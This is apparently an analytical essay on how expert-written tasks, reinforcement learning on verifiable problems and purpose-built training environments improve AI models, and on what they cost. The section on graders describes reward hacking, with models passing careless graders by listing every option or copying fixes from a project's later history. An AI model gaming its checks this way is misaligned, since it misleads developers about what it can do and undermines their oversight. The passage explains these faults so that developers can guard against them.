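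In the January test, Foody and colleagues started with GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model that completed 3.8% of the tasks at the first attempt. Training on 874 expert tasks nearly doubled this share, to less than 8%. The score rose almost in a straight line during training, which they took as a sign that more data would keep helping. But a single pass through 874 tasks is limited evidence for this, because many curves that later flatten look straight at the start.

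The second test used almost 2,000 training tasks and a newer model, GLM-4.7. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model completed 26.6% of the corporate law tasks, the best result on the leaderboard at the time. Because the starting model had also changed, the result doesn't show whether the second thousand training tasks helped as much as the first.

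The trained model's behaviour suggests that it learned a lot about office software. It ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for the original, which often failed to open the right documents. It also used about four times as many tokens per attempt, so some of the improvement requires more computing power every time the model does a task. A model only has to learn to find and open files once, so further gains would have to come from better legal and financial reasoning.

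In the September test, training on 1,928 tasks raised the score of Qwen3.5-397B, a larger open model, from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor concludes that data mattered more than algorithms, because the best of five changes to the training method added 3.9 percentage points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. This comparison understates the contribution of algorithms, because the 10 to 12 points required a working training method as well as the tasks. Before any training, repairs to the software through which a smaller model works also raised its average score from 22.7% to 28.7%. A better test would be to train the same model in the same way on tasks written by non-experts or by another model, and measure how much of the gain disappeared.

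The gains carried over to some other work. Mercor's models also improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B on office tasks that involved no programming, and the model's scores on software engineering benchmarks rose as well. But Mercor's models did no better than before on two hard academic exams. The models seem to learn a general way of working with files and tools from these tasks, but not general knowledge.

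None of these tests gives a compute multiplier, and it might be impossible to calculate one, because extra training on web pages might never teach a model to check an S corporation's payouts. The tests also used open models that trailed the frontier, so they are weak evidence of how much the same tasks would improve OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

EconoTimes reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes Surge sold practice tasks to the developer of GLM-4.6, a model that Mercor used, and that these tasks played a major role in improving it. If so, Mercor's January data nearly doubled the score of a model that had already been trained on another seller's tasks. That would be mild evidence that a second purchase can still help, at least when it covers different work.

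### When models outgrow their teachers

A task teaches a model little if the model can already do it. Suppose an expert needs h hours to draft a task and the model fails a share q of such drafts. The average time spent on each useful task is then

h / q.

If an expert takes 2 hours to draft a task, and only tasks the model fails are useful, each useful task takes an average of 4 hours when the model fails half the drafts and 40 hours when it fails one in twenty. The cost of teaching a subject therefore rises steeply as the model approaches the expert's level.

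Experts have already noticed this in some subjects. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information describes a linguistics expert who could write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't solve. With its successor, GPT-5, he managed one or two. If his pay stayed the same, each useful task cost roughly twice as much after one new model. One person's experience is thin evidence, but ChinaTalk reports that the datasets sellers offer also lose value as models improve, because developers can eventually ask a leading model to produce the examples.

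Sellers reply that demand moves on to harder work. Foody writes that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, and points to more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work that nobody has yet tested a model on. Alex Ratner, who runs Snorkel, told Reuters that all the data worth buying will need some human input for the foreseeable future, as well as automation to keep up with growing complexity. At Snorkel, experts design the tasks and rubrics, and models do much of the checking. This lowers h, which can offset a falling q for a time.

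Both men profit if the argument is right, but Mercor's tests give it some support. Even after training, its best model failed almost three quarters of the tasks on the first attempt. Experts may be running out of short questions that the best models can't answer, while long professional tasks that those models fail remain easy to find. On such tasks q is still high, at least for open models, so useful examples should still be fairly cheap to make.

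A first pass through every occupation also looks affordable. It would cost $4.8 billion, a little less than the yearly spending added up above, assuming 2,000 tasks for each of 800 occupations, 20 expert hours per task and $150 an hour including the seller's share. Millidge may still be right that full coverage would be slow and extremely expensive, because a first pass would leave models far from mastery. In Mercor's largest test, a set of about 2,000 tasks covering three occupations raised the score by 11 points. Later passes would need harder tasks that each take more hours.

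This spending would probably produce one-off gains in one occupation after another, and each gain would cost more to extend as models improve. Together, these gains could keep improving models for years. Their effect on effective compute is less clear, because a gain in tax law adds little to a forecast based on coding or general knowledge unless the working habits that Mercor and Surge observed transfer to many other kinds of work.

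The argument that models outgrow their teachers is also weaker when experts grade work than when they demonstrate it. An editor can improve the work of a better writer, and a lawyer may recognize a sound memo that would have taken her a week to write. Experts can therefore stay useful for some time after models match them at the work. According to Qiezi, Mercor told investors that human experts would remain irreplaceable in fields such as law. But it has also bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software in which models can practise with less human feedback.

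## Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of checkable tasks

For some tasks, a program can judge the result without an expert. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run code on test cases. Once a developer has such a task and a program to check the results, a model can generate its own training data by attempting the task repeatedly, which requires only more computing power. The value of a set of tasks then depends on how much a model can learn from it before the model stops improving.

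### How 16 attempts become a lesson

The best-known account of this method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score the model's attempts at maths, coding and logic problems. For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, where a program could check it. For code, a compiler ran the attempt on test cases. DeepSeek did not use another model to judge these problems, because during long training a model can learn to fool the judge.

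The model made 16 attempts at each question. If attempt i earned the reward r_i, its advantage was

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards differ from each other. Training makes the model more likely to write attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. Because the formula compares each attempt with its own group, the method has the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The full version also limits how far the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from an earlier copy of itself.

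Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the compute used on those attempts.

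For a model that solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| Chance of solving the task in one attempt | Chance that the group teaches something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 100% |

As the model improves, it starts to always solve tasks it used to solve half the time, and it stops learning from them. Meanwhile, it begins to solve some harder tasks and can learn from those. But in a fixed set, the model eventually solves nearly every task either almost always or almost never, and it learns little from further compute.

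Tasks can be reused more times than web pages, which start to lose value after about four passes. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on the same maths tasks for up to about 25 passes works nearly as well as training on fresh ones. This is probably because only the questions repeat, while the model writes new attempts on every pass and the verifier's results on them provide new information.

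### DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, the score was 86.7%. The attempts also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

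R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added example conversations, more imitation training and a second round of reinforcement learning that included general requests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
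| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The last round of reinforcement learning gives an early sign of diminishing returns. It raised the model's score on AIME from 78.1% to 79.8% and on LiveCodeBench from 64.6% to 65.9%. DeepSeek-AI says these gains were small because the model had already received so much reasoning training. The company had hardly used reinforcement learning on software engineering, though, because each attempt takes so long to check, and it reports no large improvement there over its earlier model.

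### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 processor-hours, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They used as many hours, on newer chips, for a single experimental run in their study of how such training scales. The whole study took more than 400,000 processor-hours.

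Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 maths problems, 1,000 of which they held back for testing. They fitted the share of correct attempts on the held-back problems with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B],

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, which is close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. All the compute in the world would then add only the last 6%.

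Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000, which is good evidence for the curve's shape in this setting. Extra compute in these runs meant more passes through the same problems, so A is the ceiling for a particular model on a particular task set.

Some changes raised the ceiling. When attempts could run to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model learned more slowly at first but ended higher. Larger batches, meaning more attempts per training step, had a similar effect. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different formula for updating the model also raised it considerably.

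Other changes mainly made the model learn faster. The clearest example is letting the model keep writing new attempts while training updates it, which reduces the time chips sit idle. How the advantages were scaled made little difference to the results.

Khatri and colleagues also tried dropping any problem from later passes once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the ceiling when added to their basic method. But when they started from the complete method and undid one change at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even returning to the less precise arithmetic hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model. Several of the changes may have fixed the same instability, so the evidence that larger models and longer attempts raise the ceiling is stronger than the evidence for any single change to the method.

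Developers' reports from 2026 describe steady gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on the training tasks grew log-linearly, or by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. Microsoft AI (2026) says it built the training method for its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Both companies are describing their own products. Their curves are compatible with an eventual ceiling, because the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale.

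Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show how hard it is to tell whether scores are following a straight line or a curve with a ceiling. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Up to step 200, both shapes fitted the scores about equally well. They then trained both models to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off and the line increasingly overpredicted its scores.

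### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

The pretrained model might cap the gains from reinforcement learning. The method can only reward attempts that the model actually makes, so perhaps it just teaches the model to produce its best existing solutions more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

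1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues tested models on maths, coding and problems that include images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained or instruction-tuned models they started from overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforcement-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training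 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths questions. The pretrained model gave at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. In coding, passing all the test cases by guessing is nearly impossible.

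By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its solutions, solved more problems than its starting model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning works within those the model already has. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would get past that limit.

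The main counterargument based on longer training comes from *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025). According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 processor-hours, and the trained model found solutions that the starting model could not. The training also needed several special measures to keep it stable and the model's attempts varied. Because the model was small, it may have had more left to learn than a frontier model would.

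The newer experiments by Cheng and colleagues found both effects. Most often, especially in maths, training improved the first-attempt score but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the starting model rarely solved, maths training raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Whether the 1,024-attempt score rose or fell depended on the model, the task and the training set, and adding coding problems to the maths set reversed the change on one coding benchmark.

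They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because a method the starting model uses 1% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 85% of the time.

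In their simplified explanation, a model begins each answer by choosing a strategy. Training removes the strategies it doesn't reward and keeps the model's relative preferences among the rest. Suppose that before training, a model would use strategy a on a new task 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. If training on similar tasks rewards only b and c, the model will then use b 75% of the time and c 25%. This raises its chance of success from 10% to 25% if only c works on the new task, but lowers it from 60% to zero if only a works. The model had all three strategies before training, so even solving a wider range of problems afterward doesn't prove that it learned a new one.

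The distinction between creating ability and bringing it out may matter less than it seems. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 100,000 attempts, which in practice is too rarely to learn from. If training on simpler tasks raises each step to 50%, the model succeeds about once in 32 attempts and can start to learn from the full task. Nothing here is strictly new to the model, but a developer would reasonably call the result a new ability. Getting there requires tasks at the right level of difficulty, which a fixed set may lack.

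Teachers and pretraining can also raise the limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers found tasks at the edge of a model's ability, had a teacher guide it on them, and then used reinforcement learning to strengthen what it had learned. The trained model beat the starting model on both first-attempt score and pass@256. This shows that developers can expand the range of problems a model solves, but the new material came from the teacher. In small experiments on puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with more pretraining were also better after imitation training, the step just before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks could therefore achieve more if it starts from a better pretrained model.

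### Gains on tasks outside the training set

A model that improves only on problems like those it practised would need a separate task set for every skill. The evidence that models improve more widely is mixed. Meta reports that Muse Spark also improved steadily on tasks it had not seen in training, but doesn't specify how much those tasks differed from the training tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, models that improved on the held-back maths problems generally improved on AIME too. With small batches, however, the models stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their scores on the held-back problems were still rising.

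Cheng and colleagues tested transfer to a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same maths problems, then tested both on coding, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Both models got better at maths, but on many of the other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its results on every task.

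Imitation training on maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model was usually worse for other skills. Gemma declined in every other area, and Qwen in most. The researchers think imitation strengthens only the strategies in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that reaches the right answer and so changes the original model less. Qwen's decline was probably smaller than Gemma's because the solutions came from a related model.

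As with Mercor's and Surge's office tasks, general working habits may carry over better than subject knowledge. But a developer can't infer from higher maths scores that a model has improved at law or planning, and a forecaster who counts such scores as general progress may overstate how much the model has improved overall.

### What the next gain costs

Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to extend much further. He uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the finished model think for roughly 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. In a later chart for the next model,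 o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold, which fits the estimate.

These increases added little to total training compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If it grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the total rises by only 9%. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025 and that other leading developers were close. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability before further growth in reinforcement learning required large increases in total compute.

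Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where compute grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Others have estimated that matching the gain from one such step would require the finished model to use about 1,000 times as much compute when answering. By Ord's rule, achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which no developer could afford.

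Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the 10,000-fold figure are limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a GRPO-based method. If doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps required, 10,000-fold becomes 100-fold. The experiments' training runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, though, so the same improvement may not occur at the frontier.

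Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because developers now have better and more varied tasks. This would count as a gain from better data, but Epoch AI gives no measurement of it.

The two sides agree that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI expects this extra cost to shrink, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while a newer one needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Falling costs help developers catch up, but the next improvement at the frontier may still be expensive.

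The steady gains that Meta and Microsoft reported in 2026 don't settle the dispute either. On a log-linear curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying total compute by a fixed factor, which is why Ord expects the method to become expensive. How soon that happens depends on the slope, and neither company has published enough to compare its slope with OpenAI's.

### What the ceiling applies to

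Khatri and colleagues say their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, so the limit it describes applies to the gains from training one model on one set of tasks. Adding harder tasks gives the model new problems that it solves only some of the time, so training can continue. When the researchers trained on maths and code together, performance in each subject followed its own predictable curve.

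Whether a series of such curves adds up to a recurring gain depends on where new tasks come from and what they cost. Adding tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will level off later. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with additional coding problems levelled off first. The additional set was small and the coding scores were noisy, so this result is only a reason not to assume that any extra tasks will help.

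Even with unlimited tasks, the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds at them and a reliable verifier. DeepSeek-AI considers reliable verifiers hard to build for tasks such as writing. None of these experiments directly tested whether the gains recur. A direct test would involve training one model on a series of new task sets, each matched to the model's ability at that point, and measuring how much compute each improvement of the same size takes.

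## The supply of new training environments

A model eventually learns little more from a fixed set of tasks, so developers need new ones. For pretraining, they could use web pages that people had already written for other purposes. Tasks with a working setting and a grader are much rarer, and somebody has to build most of them. Environments can replace the web as a lasting source of gains only if people or models keep building useful ones at a price developers can afford.

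### A copied website and its tasks

For an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. One of their examples is a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb, in which a model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Such an environment might have these parts (the details are invented).

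| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Copied application | A website with search filters, calendars and made-up listings |
| Starting state | 40 listings in Lisbon, of which 4 have two bedrooms and are free from 3 to 7 May |
| Task | Find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon from 3 to 7 May |
| Actions | Click on an item, type in a box, open a page |
| Grader | A program that checks whether the model chose listing 27 |

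Agents can practise better on a copy of a site than on the real one, because the copy's builder knows the right answer in advance and can restore the starting state before every attempt. Prices on the real site change, so the grader wouldn't know the right answer. Some sites also don't allow AI agents at all, and Amazon blocks most of them.

A builder can get hundreds of tasks out of one copied application by changing the city, the dates or the question. But once a model has learned to use the application's filters and calendar, another search for a cheap flat probably teaches it very little. Coding environments more often contain a single task. The model is given a software project as it stood at some point in its history and has to fix a fault so that the project's tests pass.

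### What developers pay

Most prices are private, but the interviews and a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis give a rough idea.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copied website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Contract with one seller | Often six to seven figures a quarter |

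The figure for a copied website comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), and the others come from Barber and Denain. If a $20,000 website supports 200 tasks, it costs $100 per task, which is less than the usual price of writing a task. Most of the money therefore goes to people who can think of good tasks and write reliable graders.

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser. Three hundred of them would cost about $6 million. OpenAI can reuse them for later models, and recordings of past attempts become data for other stages of training.

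Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest sum reported. This doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

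Demand is also moving between subjects. Maths and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. One interviewee thought demand for maths tasks might now be shrinking, and another said they are easy to make but improve other abilities less. Buyers increasingly want office tasks, such as updating customer records or filing expense reports, and longer tasks that involve several programs. As with expert data, the gains look like a series of one-offs.

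Mercor, which sells expert data, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argued that models can now learn almost any task that people can define and score, so environments have become the main constraint. Foody had a commercial interest in making this claim the day he announced the purchase, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described a shortage of good environments.

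### Can a task be too cheap?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay much more for each task. They work at Mechanize, which sells environments. They estimate the compute a developer will spend on one task over its lifetime:

tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts × training runs

= 500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400.

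The $15 is what xAI charged for a million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a developer could have sold the same computing time to customers. The 500,000 tokens are a forecast by Erdil and colleagues, who estimated that the average attempt took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025 and expected that number to grow fivefold in a year. They also assume that a developer uses each task in five training runs.

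They argued that a developer who spends $2,400 on computing for a task should not save money by buying a bad task for $100. They predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their best models.

Erdil and colleagues seem to use the wrong number of attempts per question. They take 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 attempts per question on each pass. R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times, so it made roughly 26 attempts at each. Using that figure instead of 64 lowers the lifetime compute cost from $2,400 to $960. Harder tasks may need more attempts, though. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a task that a model solves only once in 64 or 128 attempts.

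The other inputs may also be too high. The price customers pay for computing includes a markup, and if the developer's own cost is a third of that price, the $960 falls to $320. Many training tasks also take far fewer than 500,000 tokens.

The compute figure matters because it decides whether the expensive task is the better purchase. Suppose half of all $200 tasks turn out to be useful, compared with 90% of $2,000 tasks. The total cost of each useful task is

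(price + compute) / share that are useful.

| Compute per task | Cost per useful task at $200 | Cost per useful task at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $4,900 |
| $320 | $1,040 | $2,580 |

At Mechanize's figure, the expensive tasks are slightly better value, but at the lower figure, the cheap ones cost less than half as much. A developer can also stop using a bad task after the first few attempts, which saves most of the compute. But a model might learn more from an expensive task than from a cheap one, even when both are useful.

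A developer also can't increase spending on environments as easily as on compute. It can order more chips from existing suppliers, but it needs skilled people to write and check more environments. So spending on environments could stay at or below a tenth of spending on the compute used to train on them. The usual price of $200 to $2,000 in early 2026 was still below Mechanize's prediction, although the year was not yet over.

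Erdil and colleagues are probably right about the direction. As models take on longer work, each attempt uses more compute, and a faulty task wastes more of it. That makes it worth paying more for high-quality tasks, but it also means each new set will cost more than the last.

### Graders that models can fool

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In the Lisbon example, a careless grader might accept any answer that contains the number 27. A model that listed all 40 flats would then earn full marks, and training would make it more likely to do so again.

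Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In software tasks, for example, a model can sometimes find the fix in the project's later history. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says the coding model's developers removed this history and other clues from their environments. It also warns that a simple check can approve an environment that never runs the intended tests.

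Finding these faults takes repeated testing, so it is hard to build many environments without lowering their quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may secretly have a language model write the tasks. A lab researcher complained that many sellers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

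Models can do some of the checking. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for this kind of training, said in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, that a model can often detect a hack when it reviews an attempt afterwards. He also recommends short training runs on a new environment, because some faults appear only once a model starts learning from it. Both methods replace human work with compute, but somebody still has to decide what the task was meant to achieve.

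### Turning software projects into tasks

Public software projects already contain much of what a coding environment needs. When a programmer fixes a bug, the project often keeps a description of the problem, the fix and a test that confirms the fix works. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks built automatically from these records. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests before and after the fix. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails before the fix, and all the failing tests pass afterwards without any others breaking.

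The process started with 450,000 proposed code changes and produced 21,336 tasks, a yield of just under 5%. Other developers have reported similar totals. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. DeepSeek searched millions of records and used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model.

Like web pages, these records are a stock that people created for other reasons, and developers will use up the best ones first. There are signs this is already happening. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed startups just for their private code.

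Developers can get more tasks from the same projects by adding faults to them. SWE-smith, another method that Kourabi and Patel describe, has a model add subtle errors to working code and keeps only those that make a test fail. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes adding faults to working environments to create new tasks and make the environments harder. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has a model rebuild entire projects from a written description. It scores each environment by multiplying measures of how valid it is, how closely its parts depend on each other and how much work it involves, so a large task with an invalid test gets a low score.

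These methods greatly increase the number of tasks, but not necessarily how much a model can learn from them. A model probably learns less from the tenth fault in a project than from the first, just as it does from the tenth rewrite of a web page. None of these counts measures how much another 10,000 tasks would improve a model.

### Environments that a model builds

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives one of the clearest accounts of environments built entirely by a model. These environments made up a small part of the tasks that DeepSeek used.

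| Kind of task | Number | Setting | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Model-written |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real projects | Taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real programming tool | Taken from existing sources |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Model-built | Model-written |

To build a general task, a model first collects data on a subject, such as hotels and restaurants in Chinese cities, and stores it in a database. It then writes tools for looking up the data, along with a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the model corrects the solution or the checker. It then makes the task harder in steps, updating the solution and the checker at each one.

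One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least 4 stars, and the afternoon ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets every condition can take a long search, but a program can check a finished plan almost instantly.

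This difference allows a model to build tasks that it usually can't solve. On a sample of 50 general tasks, the model that DeepSeek used to build them solved 12% on the first attempt. GPT-5 did best, solving 62% on the first attempt and 82% within four. So most of the tasks probably had valid solutions, unless GPT-5 found ways to fool the checkers. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its V3.2 model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. A stronger model could solve some of the discarded tasks and learn from them, so the supply of useful tasks would grow as models improve.

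DeepSeek also tested whether training on the general tasks improved performance on other tasks. It took a version of V3.2 from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, although it had not trained in their environments. A model trained only in the older search and coding environments did not improve on those benchmarks. This is good evidence that a new kind of environment can restart progress.

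*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes standard post-training methods and credits better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is DeepSeek's own judgement. Training for longer also helped, so the statement doesn't show how large the gain from environments would have been with the same compute.

DeepSeek has also begun to train its model to build tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and correct. For coding tasks, one agent (a model that works through a job with software tools) designs the task and another sets up the project. Several more attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes the problems the inspector finds. The company describes the model's ability to build tasks as "far from perfect".

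People still provide much of the starting material. DeepSeek uses records of its employees' and partners' work with the model, especially cases where the model failed. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a similar process for chip engineering, which starts from real work situations that experts have reviewed. A few experts can supply many environments this way, but the process still needs someone who knows what chip engineers do.

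### Models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove human-written tasks altogether. One model invents small programming problems and solves them. For example, it might write a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item, and choose the input 4, 7, 9. Running the program gives 7, 4, and the model then has to predict this output from the program and the input. In other problems, it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

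Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky commands and gives the same output twice. The model then makes several attempts at the problem. If r is the share that succeed, the reward for inventing it is

1 − r when r is between 0 and 1, and 0 when r is exactly 0 or 1.

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for inventing a problem that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts, and nothing for one that it solves every time. As the model improves, it has to invent harder problems to earn the same reward.

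Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of a Qwen coding model this way and tested them on standard coding and maths benchmarks.

| Parameters | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on tasks that people selected. Larger models gained more. On problems similar to the training tasks, they were still improving after 200 training steps, by which point the smallest model had levelled off. Most of the gain was in maths, even though this training used only programs.

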